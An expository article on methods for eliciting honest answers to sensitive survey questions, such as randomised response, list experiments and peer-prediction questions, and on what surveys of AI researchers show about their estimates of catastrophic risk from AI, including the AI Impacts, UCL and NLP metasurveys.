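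In 2011 Mississippi voted on whether to declare in its constitution that life begins at conception. A poll taken the day before found that only 44% of likely voters planned to vote against the amendment, but the amendment failed with 57.6% against. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, used this vote to compare the methods. They surveyed by telephone 2,655 people who had voted, according to state records, in 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong.

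The official count in those counties was 65.3% against. Among people who answered yes or no to the direct question, only 40% said they had voted no, and almost a fifth of the whole sample refused to answer or said they didn't know. The simplest estimate from the list experiment was little better, at 44%, with a margin of error of 13 points.

For randomised response, people tossed a coin and said yes if it came up heads or if they had voted yes. About 31.5% of those who replied said no. Half of the no voters should have tossed heads and said yes, so doubling 31.5% gives an estimated no vote of 63%, very close to the true share.

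That success is hard to explain, because the wording protected people who had voted yes, when the embarrassing answer was no. Heads always produced a yes, so anyone who followed the rules and said no revealed that they had voted no. Perhaps the coin made people feel safe even where it didn't hide their vote, or perhaps different mistakes cancelled out.

In a practice round, people had to say yes if they tossed heads or had voted in the election. All of them had voted, so everyone should have said yes, but about 8% mistakenly said no. When the interviewers asked how that toss had come out, 65% of those who answered claimed heads. The figure was only slightly lower among people with a college education (61%) than among the rest (67%). Rosenfeld and colleagues calculated that if some people had claimed heads without tossing, the estimate of the no vote could fall to 55%, still much nearer the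 truth than the estimate from direct questioning.

A survey total that matches an official total doesn't show whether individuals answered truthfully. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, checked individual answers by having 6,505 online workers play a game that gave them a reason to cheat. In one version, workers won $2 if they reported rolling a six on an on-screen die, and the website recorded the actual roll. The survey then asked whether they had reported honestly, either directly or with one of three kinds of randomised response.

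The forced-answer design produced no less misreporting than the direct question. A variant called the crosswise model asks only whether a person's answers to a sensitive and a harmless question are the same. It got more cheaters to confess, but it also produced more false confessions. Researchers who looked only at the total number of confessions would have mistaken some of the false ones for honest answers.

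The workers were anonymous and had only a $2 lie to hide, so the test is weaker evidence about people who fear for their careers. But false positives would matter in any survey of a rare opinion. If only 2% of lab staff held some extreme view and a tenth of respondents ignored the die and answered at random, the forced-answer formula would give an estimate of nearly 7%.

Distrust distorts the estimate in the other direction. A researcher who thinks the risk is negligible may roll a one and still refuse to put "yes" beside their name, and a worried researcher may say no whatever the die shows. If a tenth of respondents always say no, a true share of 20% would be estimated at 15.5%. AI researchers are also well placed to realise that a website offering a virtual die could record the roll, as Höglinger and Jann's did, so a survey team would do better to have them roll their own die.

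List experiments may fail to reveal the truth even when the sample is large. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, estimated how many online survey workers had ever used AI to help complete a study. Asked directly, 11.3% of 504 workers said they had. A double list experiment with 1,996 others gave 14.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate group of 408 weekly ChatGPT users, shared chat histories showed that 68% had done so. This group was not a random sample of workers, but about 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly, so both survey estimates were probably much too low. Some workers may have forgotten using AI, which greater privacy would not correct.

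### Surveys of researchers

Surveys have used randomised response to ask scientists about their own misconduct. The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, described in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, used it with 6,813 academics and estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. That is precise enough to be useful, but the survey drew on every academic field in the country. In an earlier survey of economists, randomised response did not bring the hoped-for advantage over asking directly, according to the review *Research misconduct* (2013).

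Roberts and St. John (2014), in *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct*, ran a list experiment on British biologists. Only 187 took part, and many of them didn't finish. The results suggested that 69% had put an undeserving author on a paper, while only 29% admitted it when asked directly, so the method may have uncovered misconduct that direct questions missed. But it also produced an impossible estimate, that minus 32% had taken someone else's idea. The standard errors ranged from about 11 to 14 points, close to what the formula predicts for a group this size.

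No published survey appears to have used either method on AI researchers. The nearest example is *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026), which gave list experiments to three of the AI models such researchers build. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered yes when asked directly whether torture or mass surveillance can sometimes be justified, but it reported higher counts when a list included either statement. Chupilkin could give each list to a model 100 times, which avoids the shortage of respondents. He also added a plainly false statement to some lists to check that a longer list did not raise the count by itself. A survey of people could copy that check, but it would need another group of respondents.

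Going by the 17% response rate, a survey team trying randomised response on AI researchers could expect about 510 replies from 3,000 invitations. If it gave half the respondents a die and asked the other half directly, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 13 points between the two groups' estimated rates of worry. For the gap to be that wide, many researchers would have to be hiding their worry. If 20% were worried, for example, only about 7% could be admitting it when asked directly.

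## What have anonymous surveys of AI researchers found?

Survey teams have emailed AI researchers direct questions about catastrophe, without using dice or lists to hide individual answers. The two largest surveys led to headlines that seem to contradict each other. In one survey, the median researcher put the chance that AI causes something like human extinction at 5%. In the other, only 3% of researchers named existential risk (extinction or another irreversible catastrophe) when asked what worries them most about AI.

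### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023 the group tried to email everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It reached about 18,500 people, and 2,778 (15%) replied. The 2022 round went to half the authors at two of those conferences and drew 738 replies (17%). Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also pay for work on reducing risks from AI, funded the research.

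In 2023, AI Impacts sent respondents a private link, promised to anonymise the results, and offered them $50. The survey was confidential but not strictly anonymous. The team later looked up the backgrounds of people who hadn't replied, so it must have known who had. Respondents who trusted AI Impacts had little to fear from their employers, but the promise didn't remove any motive to please or annoy AI Impacts itself.

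Each person answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone also received a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Here they had to assume that such machines will exist, and divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues obtained these answers in 2023:

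| Outcome | People answering | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. Half of the respondents said 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged about 30%. The median alone describes the field poorly, because many researchers think the risk is far higher than 5% and many think it is close to zero. But exaggerated answers can raise the mean more easily than the median, so both figures are useful.

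Between the two survey rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and many prominent people signed two public letters about the dangers of AI. Yet the average probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. If respondents had simply been repeating the public mood, both figures should have risen. The 2023 round covered more venues, but respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest.

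Another team had offered 524 machine-learning researchers the same five outcomes in 2019. Their median for "extremely bad" was 2%.

### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by researchers in a University College London (UCL) department that studies science and its place in society. They thought a few powerful voices were dominating the public debate. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020. They offered no payment, and the paper describes a consent form and an ethics review but no promise of anonymity. The final dataset contains 4,260 responses, a response rate of about 4%.

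In one survey, 3,718 respondents wrote a response to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The survey team sorted the responses into 51 categories, assigning each to as many as three. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or about 126 people.

That percentage depends on how the team divided answers into categories. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One respondent wrote, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most things). The team filed this under safety, although the respondent may well have had extinction in mind. Adding these four categories to the original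 percentage gives 12% at most, or less if some answers appear in more than one category. Merging categories also raises the total for other concerns, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

Even 12% is a small minority, so the survey is good evidence that most AI researchers don't put catastrophe first. Karanam, a member of the survey team, titled an article about it *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered, "Our survey suggests not". The survey is much weaker evidence for that claim, because it asked for only one worry, and anyone with several serious worries had to leave out the rest.

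### How 5% and 3% can both be true

Suppose each of 100 researchers thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of filling elections with fake news. When they are asked for the one thing that worries them most, 97 name fake news, because it is nearly certain and already happening, and three name extinction. For extinction, the median probability is 5% and the mention rate is 3%.

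The same 100 people could give the same answers to the open question whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.01% or at 20%. The UCL result is therefore consistent with almost any probability researchers would give, and the AI Impacts result doesn't show what they worry about.

Researchers could sincerely believe in a 5% chance of everyone dying and still name fake news in answer to the open question, because people don't generally rank their worries by expected deaths, and a danger that might arrive decades from now is easy to set aside. The respondents to AI Impacts seem to have thought this way about a related problem, that an advanced AI might do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54% called it at least a "very important" problem, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. A sceptic could still argue that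 5% of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, and that nobody who really believed this would name fake news. On this view, the open question reveals what researchers believe, and they gave the 5% only because a form asked for a number. That may be true of some of them.

The two surveys' results are more similar when their questions are more alike. AI Impacts also asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. In the UCL survey, disinformation was also among the three harms that researchers most often picked from a checklist.

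### Framing effects

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take part in its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that just asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence, and that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided they are.

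AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that it deliberately asked about extinction in several ways to see whether the wording mattered. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. The median estimate was 5% or 10% for every wording.

The second question in the table can't sensibly get a higher answer than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet its median was 10%, twice as high. Much of the reason is that people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of a group says 10% or above. That share was 47% for the first question and 51% for the second, and with groups of this size, a four-point difference could easily be chance. A difference between 5% and 10% in the median of a survey like this therefore means little.

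The means support Dietterich better. Respondents asked about extinction or disempowerment on its own gave an average probability of 16.2%. When respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, they gave "extremely bad" an average of only 9%, even though that category is, if anything, broader and they were told to assume very powerful AI. Listing the good outcomes alongside the bad ones seems to have made the bad ones look less likely. The median for "extremely bad" was still 5%, which is not negligible.

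Wording also changed forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Respondents who were asked how many years it would take for the chance of arrival to reach 50% gave a combined answer of 17 years. Others were asked for the chance of arrival within set numbers of years, and their answers implied that it would reach 50% in 34 years. Grace and colleagues accept that such shifts are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy.

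In an experiment with members of the public, people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who wrote a percentage. If AI researchers react in the same way, a 5% answer could reflect a belief closer to 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts doubts this because someone who thinks the chance is tiny would naturally write 0% or 1%, and many respondents wrote numbers well above 5%, which are hard to explain as confused attempts at tiny ones. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had more practice with such numbers, gave similar or somewhat higher answers.

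Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, including some who couldn't remember thinking about it at all, also gave a median of 5%. Their answers are harder to interpret. Some may have used 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and anonymity doesn't help people report a belief they have hardly formed.

None of the questions is about extinction alone. AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the 5%. A newspaper that reports a 5% chance of human extinction therefore omits the other outcomes the question covers.

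Some critics object more broadly that nobody has a valid technical basis for such forecasts. AI Impacts answers that governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway. It adds that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk. A survey of sincere guesses can refute that claim even if the guesses are bad. AI Impacts recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates of the risk itself.

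### People who don't reply

About 85% of the people AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not answer. How different would they have to be to change the result? On the question that everyone received, 58% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%. If only 48% of the people who stayed away would have done so, then the share among everyone invited is

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 48% = 49.5%

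and the true median is below 5%. A gap of ten points between those who reply and those who don't would be enough. The median might then fall only to 3% or so, which few people would find reassuring, but "at least 5%" is less secure than a sample of 2,778 makes it sound.

AI Impacts has several reasons to think the gap is small. Its invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most people couldn't decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. If the questions about extinction had put sceptics off, more people should have dropped out. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have been safety campaigners. Payment probably helped too, because money attracts people who don't care about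 the topic, and a pilot group offered $50 replied at a substantially higher rate than one offered nothing.

The known differences between groups don't all skew the results in the same direction. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People whose first degree was from Asia also replied less often, but those who did reply gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so counting more of them would have made the results more alarming.

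Still, Dietterich is a clear case of someone who stayed away because of his opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common this is. As a better test, AI Impacts suggests offering some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents answer differently.

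Some critics also suspect that AI Impacts had a financial reason to find alarming results. AI Impacts replies that money for this work has been easy to get, and that it spent about $100,000 on rewards meant to reduce bias. It could still have unconsciously favored certain questions, but the full questionnaire is public, so critics can check.

The UCL survey is more vulnerable to all of these problems. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started, and only 5,318 people finished. The analysis includes only finishers who had also agreed to the consent form, and about a fifth of the completed questionnaires are missing from the final dataset. Requiring consent can bias the results if people with something to lose are less willing to sign. The team also assumes some self-selection. Respondents weren't paid, so those who took part were probably more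 likely to have something to say about AI and society, though it is hard to guess whether such people worry more or less about extinction.

### Surveys of smaller groups

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their views on AI risk and their familiarity with ideas about it. While 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could be because learning about the ideas makes people worry more. It could also be because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and people who find the arguments silly have little reason to learn the vocabulary. A survey taken at a single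 time can't separate these explanations.

The median is much higher among people who work on the problem. In February 2026, leading figures in AI safety at a meeting about existential risk gave a median of 25%. A high number is unsurprising, since people who think the danger is slight are rarely invited to such a meeting. Some attendees also filled in the survey after reading memos that stressed particular dangers. The figure is useful for checking whether this community's public warnings match its private views, but not for estimating what AI researchers in general believe.

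The 25% median is the 30th lowest answer from the 59 people who agreed to let others see their answers. If another 20 people had answered but refused to share, and all of them had given higher figures, the true median would be the 40th lowest of the 59, which could be well above 25%. If all 20 had given lower figures, it would be the 20th lowest. People can decide whether to share after seeing their own number, so those who find theirs embarrassing can withhold it. A safety leader may be embarrassed by a low number as well as by a very high one.

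### Opinion since 2024

All the large surveys described so far are old by the standards of AI. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the UCL team had collected its responses before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI Impacts ran its fourth round in 2024, but its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026.

A newer survey suggests that opinion has moved. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35% chose a slower speed, while 27% chose the current speed and 39% a faster one.

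The rise from 35% to over half in three years may not show that researchers changed their minds, although events in 2026 gave them plenty of reason to. The AI Impacts question covered AI progress in general, offered no option to stop, and asked about optimism, not policy. A researcher could want frontier labs to slow down and everyone else to speed up. Interpreting the new figure also requires knowing who paid for the survey, who was invited, how many replied and how the question was worded. If the invitations went mainly to people who already followed the safety debate, a majority of that group might have favored slowing down in 2023 too.

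The Movchan agency's figure that 82% are silent on safety is hard to interpret without knowing whom the agency counted and how it chose them. If it simply counted people who haven't posted about safety, the figure is little evidence of what they believe, since people with any view might not post.

### The missing public answers

These surveys are weak evidence of whether researchers hide their views, because nobody has compared the answers with what the same people say in public. If a well-known professor tells a newspaper that the risk is 1%, the survey median of 5% doesn't show that she privately thinks it is higher. She may be one of the 42% of respondents in the 2023 survey who anonymously put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome below 5%.

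A researcher who privately puts the chance of disaster from AI at 5% can sincerely play down the danger in public if she also believes that most people who talk about it are confused. She might even sound as if she saw no risk at all, without lying or giving in to anyone. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 people how far concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research, and over half said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

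The surveys also don't test Jacob Coxon's claim about the people building AI. He was talking about frontier labs and the end of this decade, while the nearest question AI Impacts asked covers 100 years and was answered by researchers from the whole field. AI Impacts did find a median of at least 5% among researchers in both industry and academia, and it found that seniority made little difference. This doesn't support the idea that senior researchers in general worry more, though Samuel Marks was speaking only of Anthropic.

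The UCL team also found that researchers at companies were more likely than those in other sectors to say that the public worries too much about AI, and that almost none of them named environmental damage as their main worry. Both answers would suit their employers, but company researchers were also more likely to name hype and job losses, which would not. Even the convenient answers could be sincere, since people who think the public worries too much may be happier to work for an AI company.

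A survey team could ask respondents what they have said about AI risk in public and compare it with their private answers. Because public statements could be used to re-identify respondents, it would be safer to ask only whether the risk estimate they would give a journalist under their own name is higher than, lower than or about the same as the one they just gave. Some people wouldn't admit to a difference. If many did, the direction would show whether the pressure to overstate or to understate risk in public was stronger. The team could also compare lab staff with academics and safety organisations without publishing anything a colleague could use to identify a respondent.

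## What can be learned by asking researchers to predict their peers' answers?

Researchers who won't admit to hiding their own views may still be willing to talk about their colleagues. A survey could ask staff at a frontier lab what share of their colleagues would put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. A worried employee can answer "about half" without claiming the view as her own.

Survey teams ask researchers to predict their peers' answers for two purposes. Some want to know what the respondent thinks, and ask about her colleagues to avoid asking her directly. Others want her prediction itself, so that they can compare it with her colleagues' answers. Because the wording can be identical, answers are easy to misinterpret.

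### Projective questions and false consensus

A *projective question* asks respondents about other people in the hope that they will describe themselves. In *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning*, Fisher (1993) found that people gave less flattering answers when asked what others would do than when asked about themselves, but only on subjects where one answer looked better than another.

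Some people take the question about their peers literally. An employee who thinks the risk is negligible but works among worried colleagues will truthfully say that most of them are worried. Anyone who treats her answer as an indirect report of her own view will mistakenly count her as worried.

Still, people's guesses about others tend to reveal something about themselves. Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's". Those who agreed guessed that 62% of other students would also agree, while those who refused guessed 33%. The psychologists named this the *false consensus effect*, because people seemed to overestimate how many others were like them.

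Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that such guesses can be perfectly rational. Suppose a researcher has no idea how common a view is and considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. Her own answer is then a sample of one. If she knows *n* people's answers, including her own, and *k* of them are yes, her best estimate of the share is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Someone who knows only that she would say yes should guess that 2/3 of others would say yes, and someone who knows only that he would say no should guess 1/3. This 33-point gap is slightly wider than the gap between the two groups of students.

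The gap should shrink as people learn more about each other. If both researchers also know the answers of ten randomly chosen colleagues, two of whom said yes, their guesses should be 4/13 (31%) and 3/13 (23%). *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) found that people gave their own answer too much weight even when they had information about others, so some of the effect seems to be a mistake.

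In Dawes's simplest case, a survey team could use the guesses to estimate how many people hold a view. If 40% of a lab's staff hold it, the average guess will be 0.4 × 67% + 0.6 × 33% = 47%, and the formula 3 × 47% − 100% recovers roughly 40%. But the formula also triples any error, so a rumour that raised everyone's guess by 5 points would raise the estimate by 15. Among colleagues who know each other well, guesses will also differ so little that the team could infer almost nothing from them about the person guessing. The Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme, relies on the same link between people's views and their guesses.

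### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Philosophers surveyed their own profession in 2009 and asked its members to predict the results. The organisers suspected that a field's received wisdom rests on "what most people think most people think". Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, copied the idea for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They ran their survey in May and June 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what researchers believe now.

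Respondents read 32 statements and chose between "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree". They had no neutral option, but could say that a question was ill-posed, that they knew too little, or that they preferred not to answer. After each group of statements, they guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree with each one, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). In the call for participants on LINGUIST List, the organizers promised to publish the data in a form that would prevent re-identification.

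The team wanted people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 met this condition, about 5% of the 6,323 who were eligible. Among respondents, 37% had found the survey through Twitter and 73% were academics. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the main professional association.

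The conference version of the paper (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) lists the average guess next to the actual level of agreement for every statement. The table shows five of the largest errors in these guesses, followed by two statements about AI's effects on society.

| Statement (shortened) | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
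| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 47% | 25% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |

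In 2022, NLP researchers greatly overestimated their peers' support for scaling, but their average guess about their peers' views on catastrophe was almost exactly right. They were also within two points on how many thought the field should give priority to understanding AGI. This is evidence against pluralistic ignorance about AI risk, at least in that group.

But the average guess can be accurate even when many individual guesses are not. Michael and colleagues counted each guess as the midpoint of its range, so if 55% of people had chosen 0–20% and the other 45% had chosen 60–80%, the average would also have been 37%, although nobody would have picked the range containing the true figure. The guesses showed a milder version of this for a statement that governments should regulate NLP. The average guess was 35% and actual agreement was 41%, but 31% of respondents guessed below 20%.

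It is also unclear what the 36% were agreeing to. A member of the survey team reported in *Survey of NLP Researchers* that people interpreted the catastrophe statement in widely different ways, including an AI failing in unfamiliar conditions and launching weapons. A commenter there pointed out that "plausible" might mean a 1% chance to one person and "not impossible" to another. Other respondents told the team that they rejected the statement only because nuclear war was too high a threshold.

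Michael and colleagues suggest that the other guesses were so far off because prominent voices and social media may distort people's picture of the field, and because people who are unsure may guess something near 50%. Guessing near 50% could explain most of the error on benchmarks, since someone who went halfway from 88% to 50% would guess 69%. But it can't explain the error on dubious research, where the average guess fell on the other side of 50% from the true figure. It also can't explain why people guessed that 38% of the field thought NLP would need explicit linguistic structure to solve some important problems, when the true figure was 50%.

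Respondents may also have pictured a field with more industry researchers than the sample had. But 68% of industry respondents wanted to draw more on neighbouring sciences, still far above the average guess of 53%.

Michael and colleagues found that people who were more confident in their guesses were not more accurate. Those who called themselves completely confident missed by an average of 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

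### Newer surveys of AI researchers

No published survey appears to have asked staff at frontier labs to predict their colleagues' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The closest recent examples involve other questions or other groups.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how likely it was that computers capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040, and what the median answer of their own expert group would be. Part of each person's payment depended on the accuracy of such guesses. The 18 experts in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but their median was 50%. Seven professional forecasters overestimated theirs, guessing 30% when it was 15%.

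Caviola and Saad suggest that professional pressure may stop people from saying that digital minds may come soon, so everyone thinks the belief is rarer than it is. Another explanation they offer is that the survey attracted people who expected digital minds unusually early, and that respondents didn't allow for this. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* gives some support to the second explanation. It surveyed a larger and more representative sample of AI researchers, whose median estimate put a 50% chance at 2050, ten years later than in Caviola and Saad's survey. The 32% may therefore have described the profession better than it described the 18 people who answered.

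AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, most of whom found it through posts on two online forums. The respondents accurately predicted which research directions their community favoured. But they wrongly thought that most of their peers expected AGI within five years, and that their peers saw safety research as incompatible with work on making AI more capable.

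Here, people thought their peers expected AGI sooner than those peers did. People who expect AGI later may keep quiet about it in a community that respects those who raise the alarm, or the people who expect it soonest may write the most.

AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They predicted that their community would consider AI risk among the most promising causes, but as a group they rated global health and animal welfare higher. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* cited larger surveys in which highly engaged members prioritized causes focused on the long-term future, while less engaged members preferred causes with nearer benefits. The respondents may have guessed wrong because they were picturing the highly engaged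 members.

### Bensinger's survey of AI safety researchers

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. He also asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. He received 44 replies.

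Before releasing his survey results, Bensinger described his method in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* and invited readers to guess the results. For the question about safety research, one reader predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6%, and another predicted 18% and 10%. The actual mean was 30% and the median was 20%. For the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, the mean was 40% and the median was 30%. A third reader had expected averages of around 20% for both questions.

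The reader who predicted a median of 10% had a personal estimate of 20%, which was the true median, and couldn't remember why they had expected others to be less worried. This looks like a small example of pluralistic ignorance.

Bensinger thought that optimists were more likely than pessimists to publish numerical estimates, which would have misled anyone who used those estimates to guess what their peers believed. He argued that someone who calls a risk small but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it probable sounds like a crank. Pessimists might also fear causing a panic or being accused of it. After two conversations with people likely to find high probabilities off-putting, one commenter noticed that they had unintentionally given lower forecasts than usual of how soon powerful AI would arrive.

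But the results depended heavily on who replied. On the question about safety research, respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a mean answer of 70%, while those who named another employer gave a mean of 19% and a median of 10%, almost exactly what the second reader had predicted for the whole group. Another 17 people named no employer. Bensinger acknowledged that his job and known views might have influenced people's answers.

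Another survey of much the same community asked about existential catastrophe from AI of any kind. That question was broader than Bensinger's, so it should have produced higher estimates, but the mean was 23% and the median 10%. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. The survey's list of possible answers had 14 probabilities below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Both surveys withheld respondents' names, so fear of publicity can't explain why their results differed.

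Bensinger himself erred in the other direction. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a disaster like the one in his first question above 10%. In 2021 only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group (58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that the result cast doubt on his original claim.

### When 40% hold a view and the average guess is 15%

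Suppose a survey of AI researchers finds that 40% hold some alarming view, but that respondents guessed on average that 15% of their peers do. This gap alone doesn't show that many of the 40% are afraid to speak. A tendency to guess near 50% can't explain it, since that would have produced a guess above 40%, but two other explanations are harder to dismiss.

The respondents may be unrepresentative. If 150 of 1,000 researchers hold the view, and 38% of them reply compared with 10% of the others, the survey will receive 57 replies from those who hold it and 85 from those who don't. Then 40% of respondents would hold the view, even though the average guess of 15% was right for the whole field. The overall response rate would be 14%, close to that of AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

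Researchers may also be guessing their peers' views from what they read. In the NLP survey, 18% of respondents posted regularly on Twitter. If 15% of regular posters held a view, compared with 45% of everyone else, about 40% of the field would hold it, but anyone who judged by the posts would guess 15%. The people who never post might still be willing to give their opinion to anyone who asked.

A survey team can check for both problems. It can ask respondents to guess the answers of both the survey's participants and the whole field, to see whether they think the sample is unusual. It can also ask whether they have told their colleagues what they think. Most importantly, it should include some questions that people have little reason to lie about. NLP researchers' guesses were off by 23 points on benchmarks and 29 points on neighbouring sciences, subjects that carry little career risk. A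 25-point gap on AI risk would therefore be weak evidence of fear unless the same people guessed much more accurately about safer subjects.

Accurate guesses wouldn't show that researchers are candid in public, either. If people at the labs routinely confide in each other, as Jacob Coxon's account suggests, they will predict one another's private answers well, and there will be no pluralistic ignorance among them. Their toned-down public statements would still mislead outsiders. Their guesses would then be valuable as testimony about their colleagues. If they have been misleading each other as well, their guesses will just reflect the public mood. An outsider can't tell from the guesses alone which is happening.

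### Would correcting the guesses change what people do?

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested what happens when people learn that others agree with them. They brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same neighbourhood, and asked each man privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Of the men, 87% said yes, but on average the men guessed that only 63% of their group would. A separate list experiment put support at about 80%, so the men were probably not just being polite to the researchers.

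The economists then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group, and offered every man a choice between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men told the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. The difference in how many wives worked outside the home was small and not statistically significant.

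AI researchers might respond less to learning their peers' views than the Saudi men did. The men learned that a large majority agreed with them, whereas an employee who learns that 40% of her colleagues share her worry, rather than the 15% she had assumed, is still in a minority. Signing up for the service was also fairly discreet, unlike giving a newspaper a probability of extinction. The information changed what the men believed about their neighbours, whose disapproval they feared. An AI researcher who fears ridicule from colleagues may be in a similar position, but one who fears a manager or a funder will not be reassured by a survey of colleagues.

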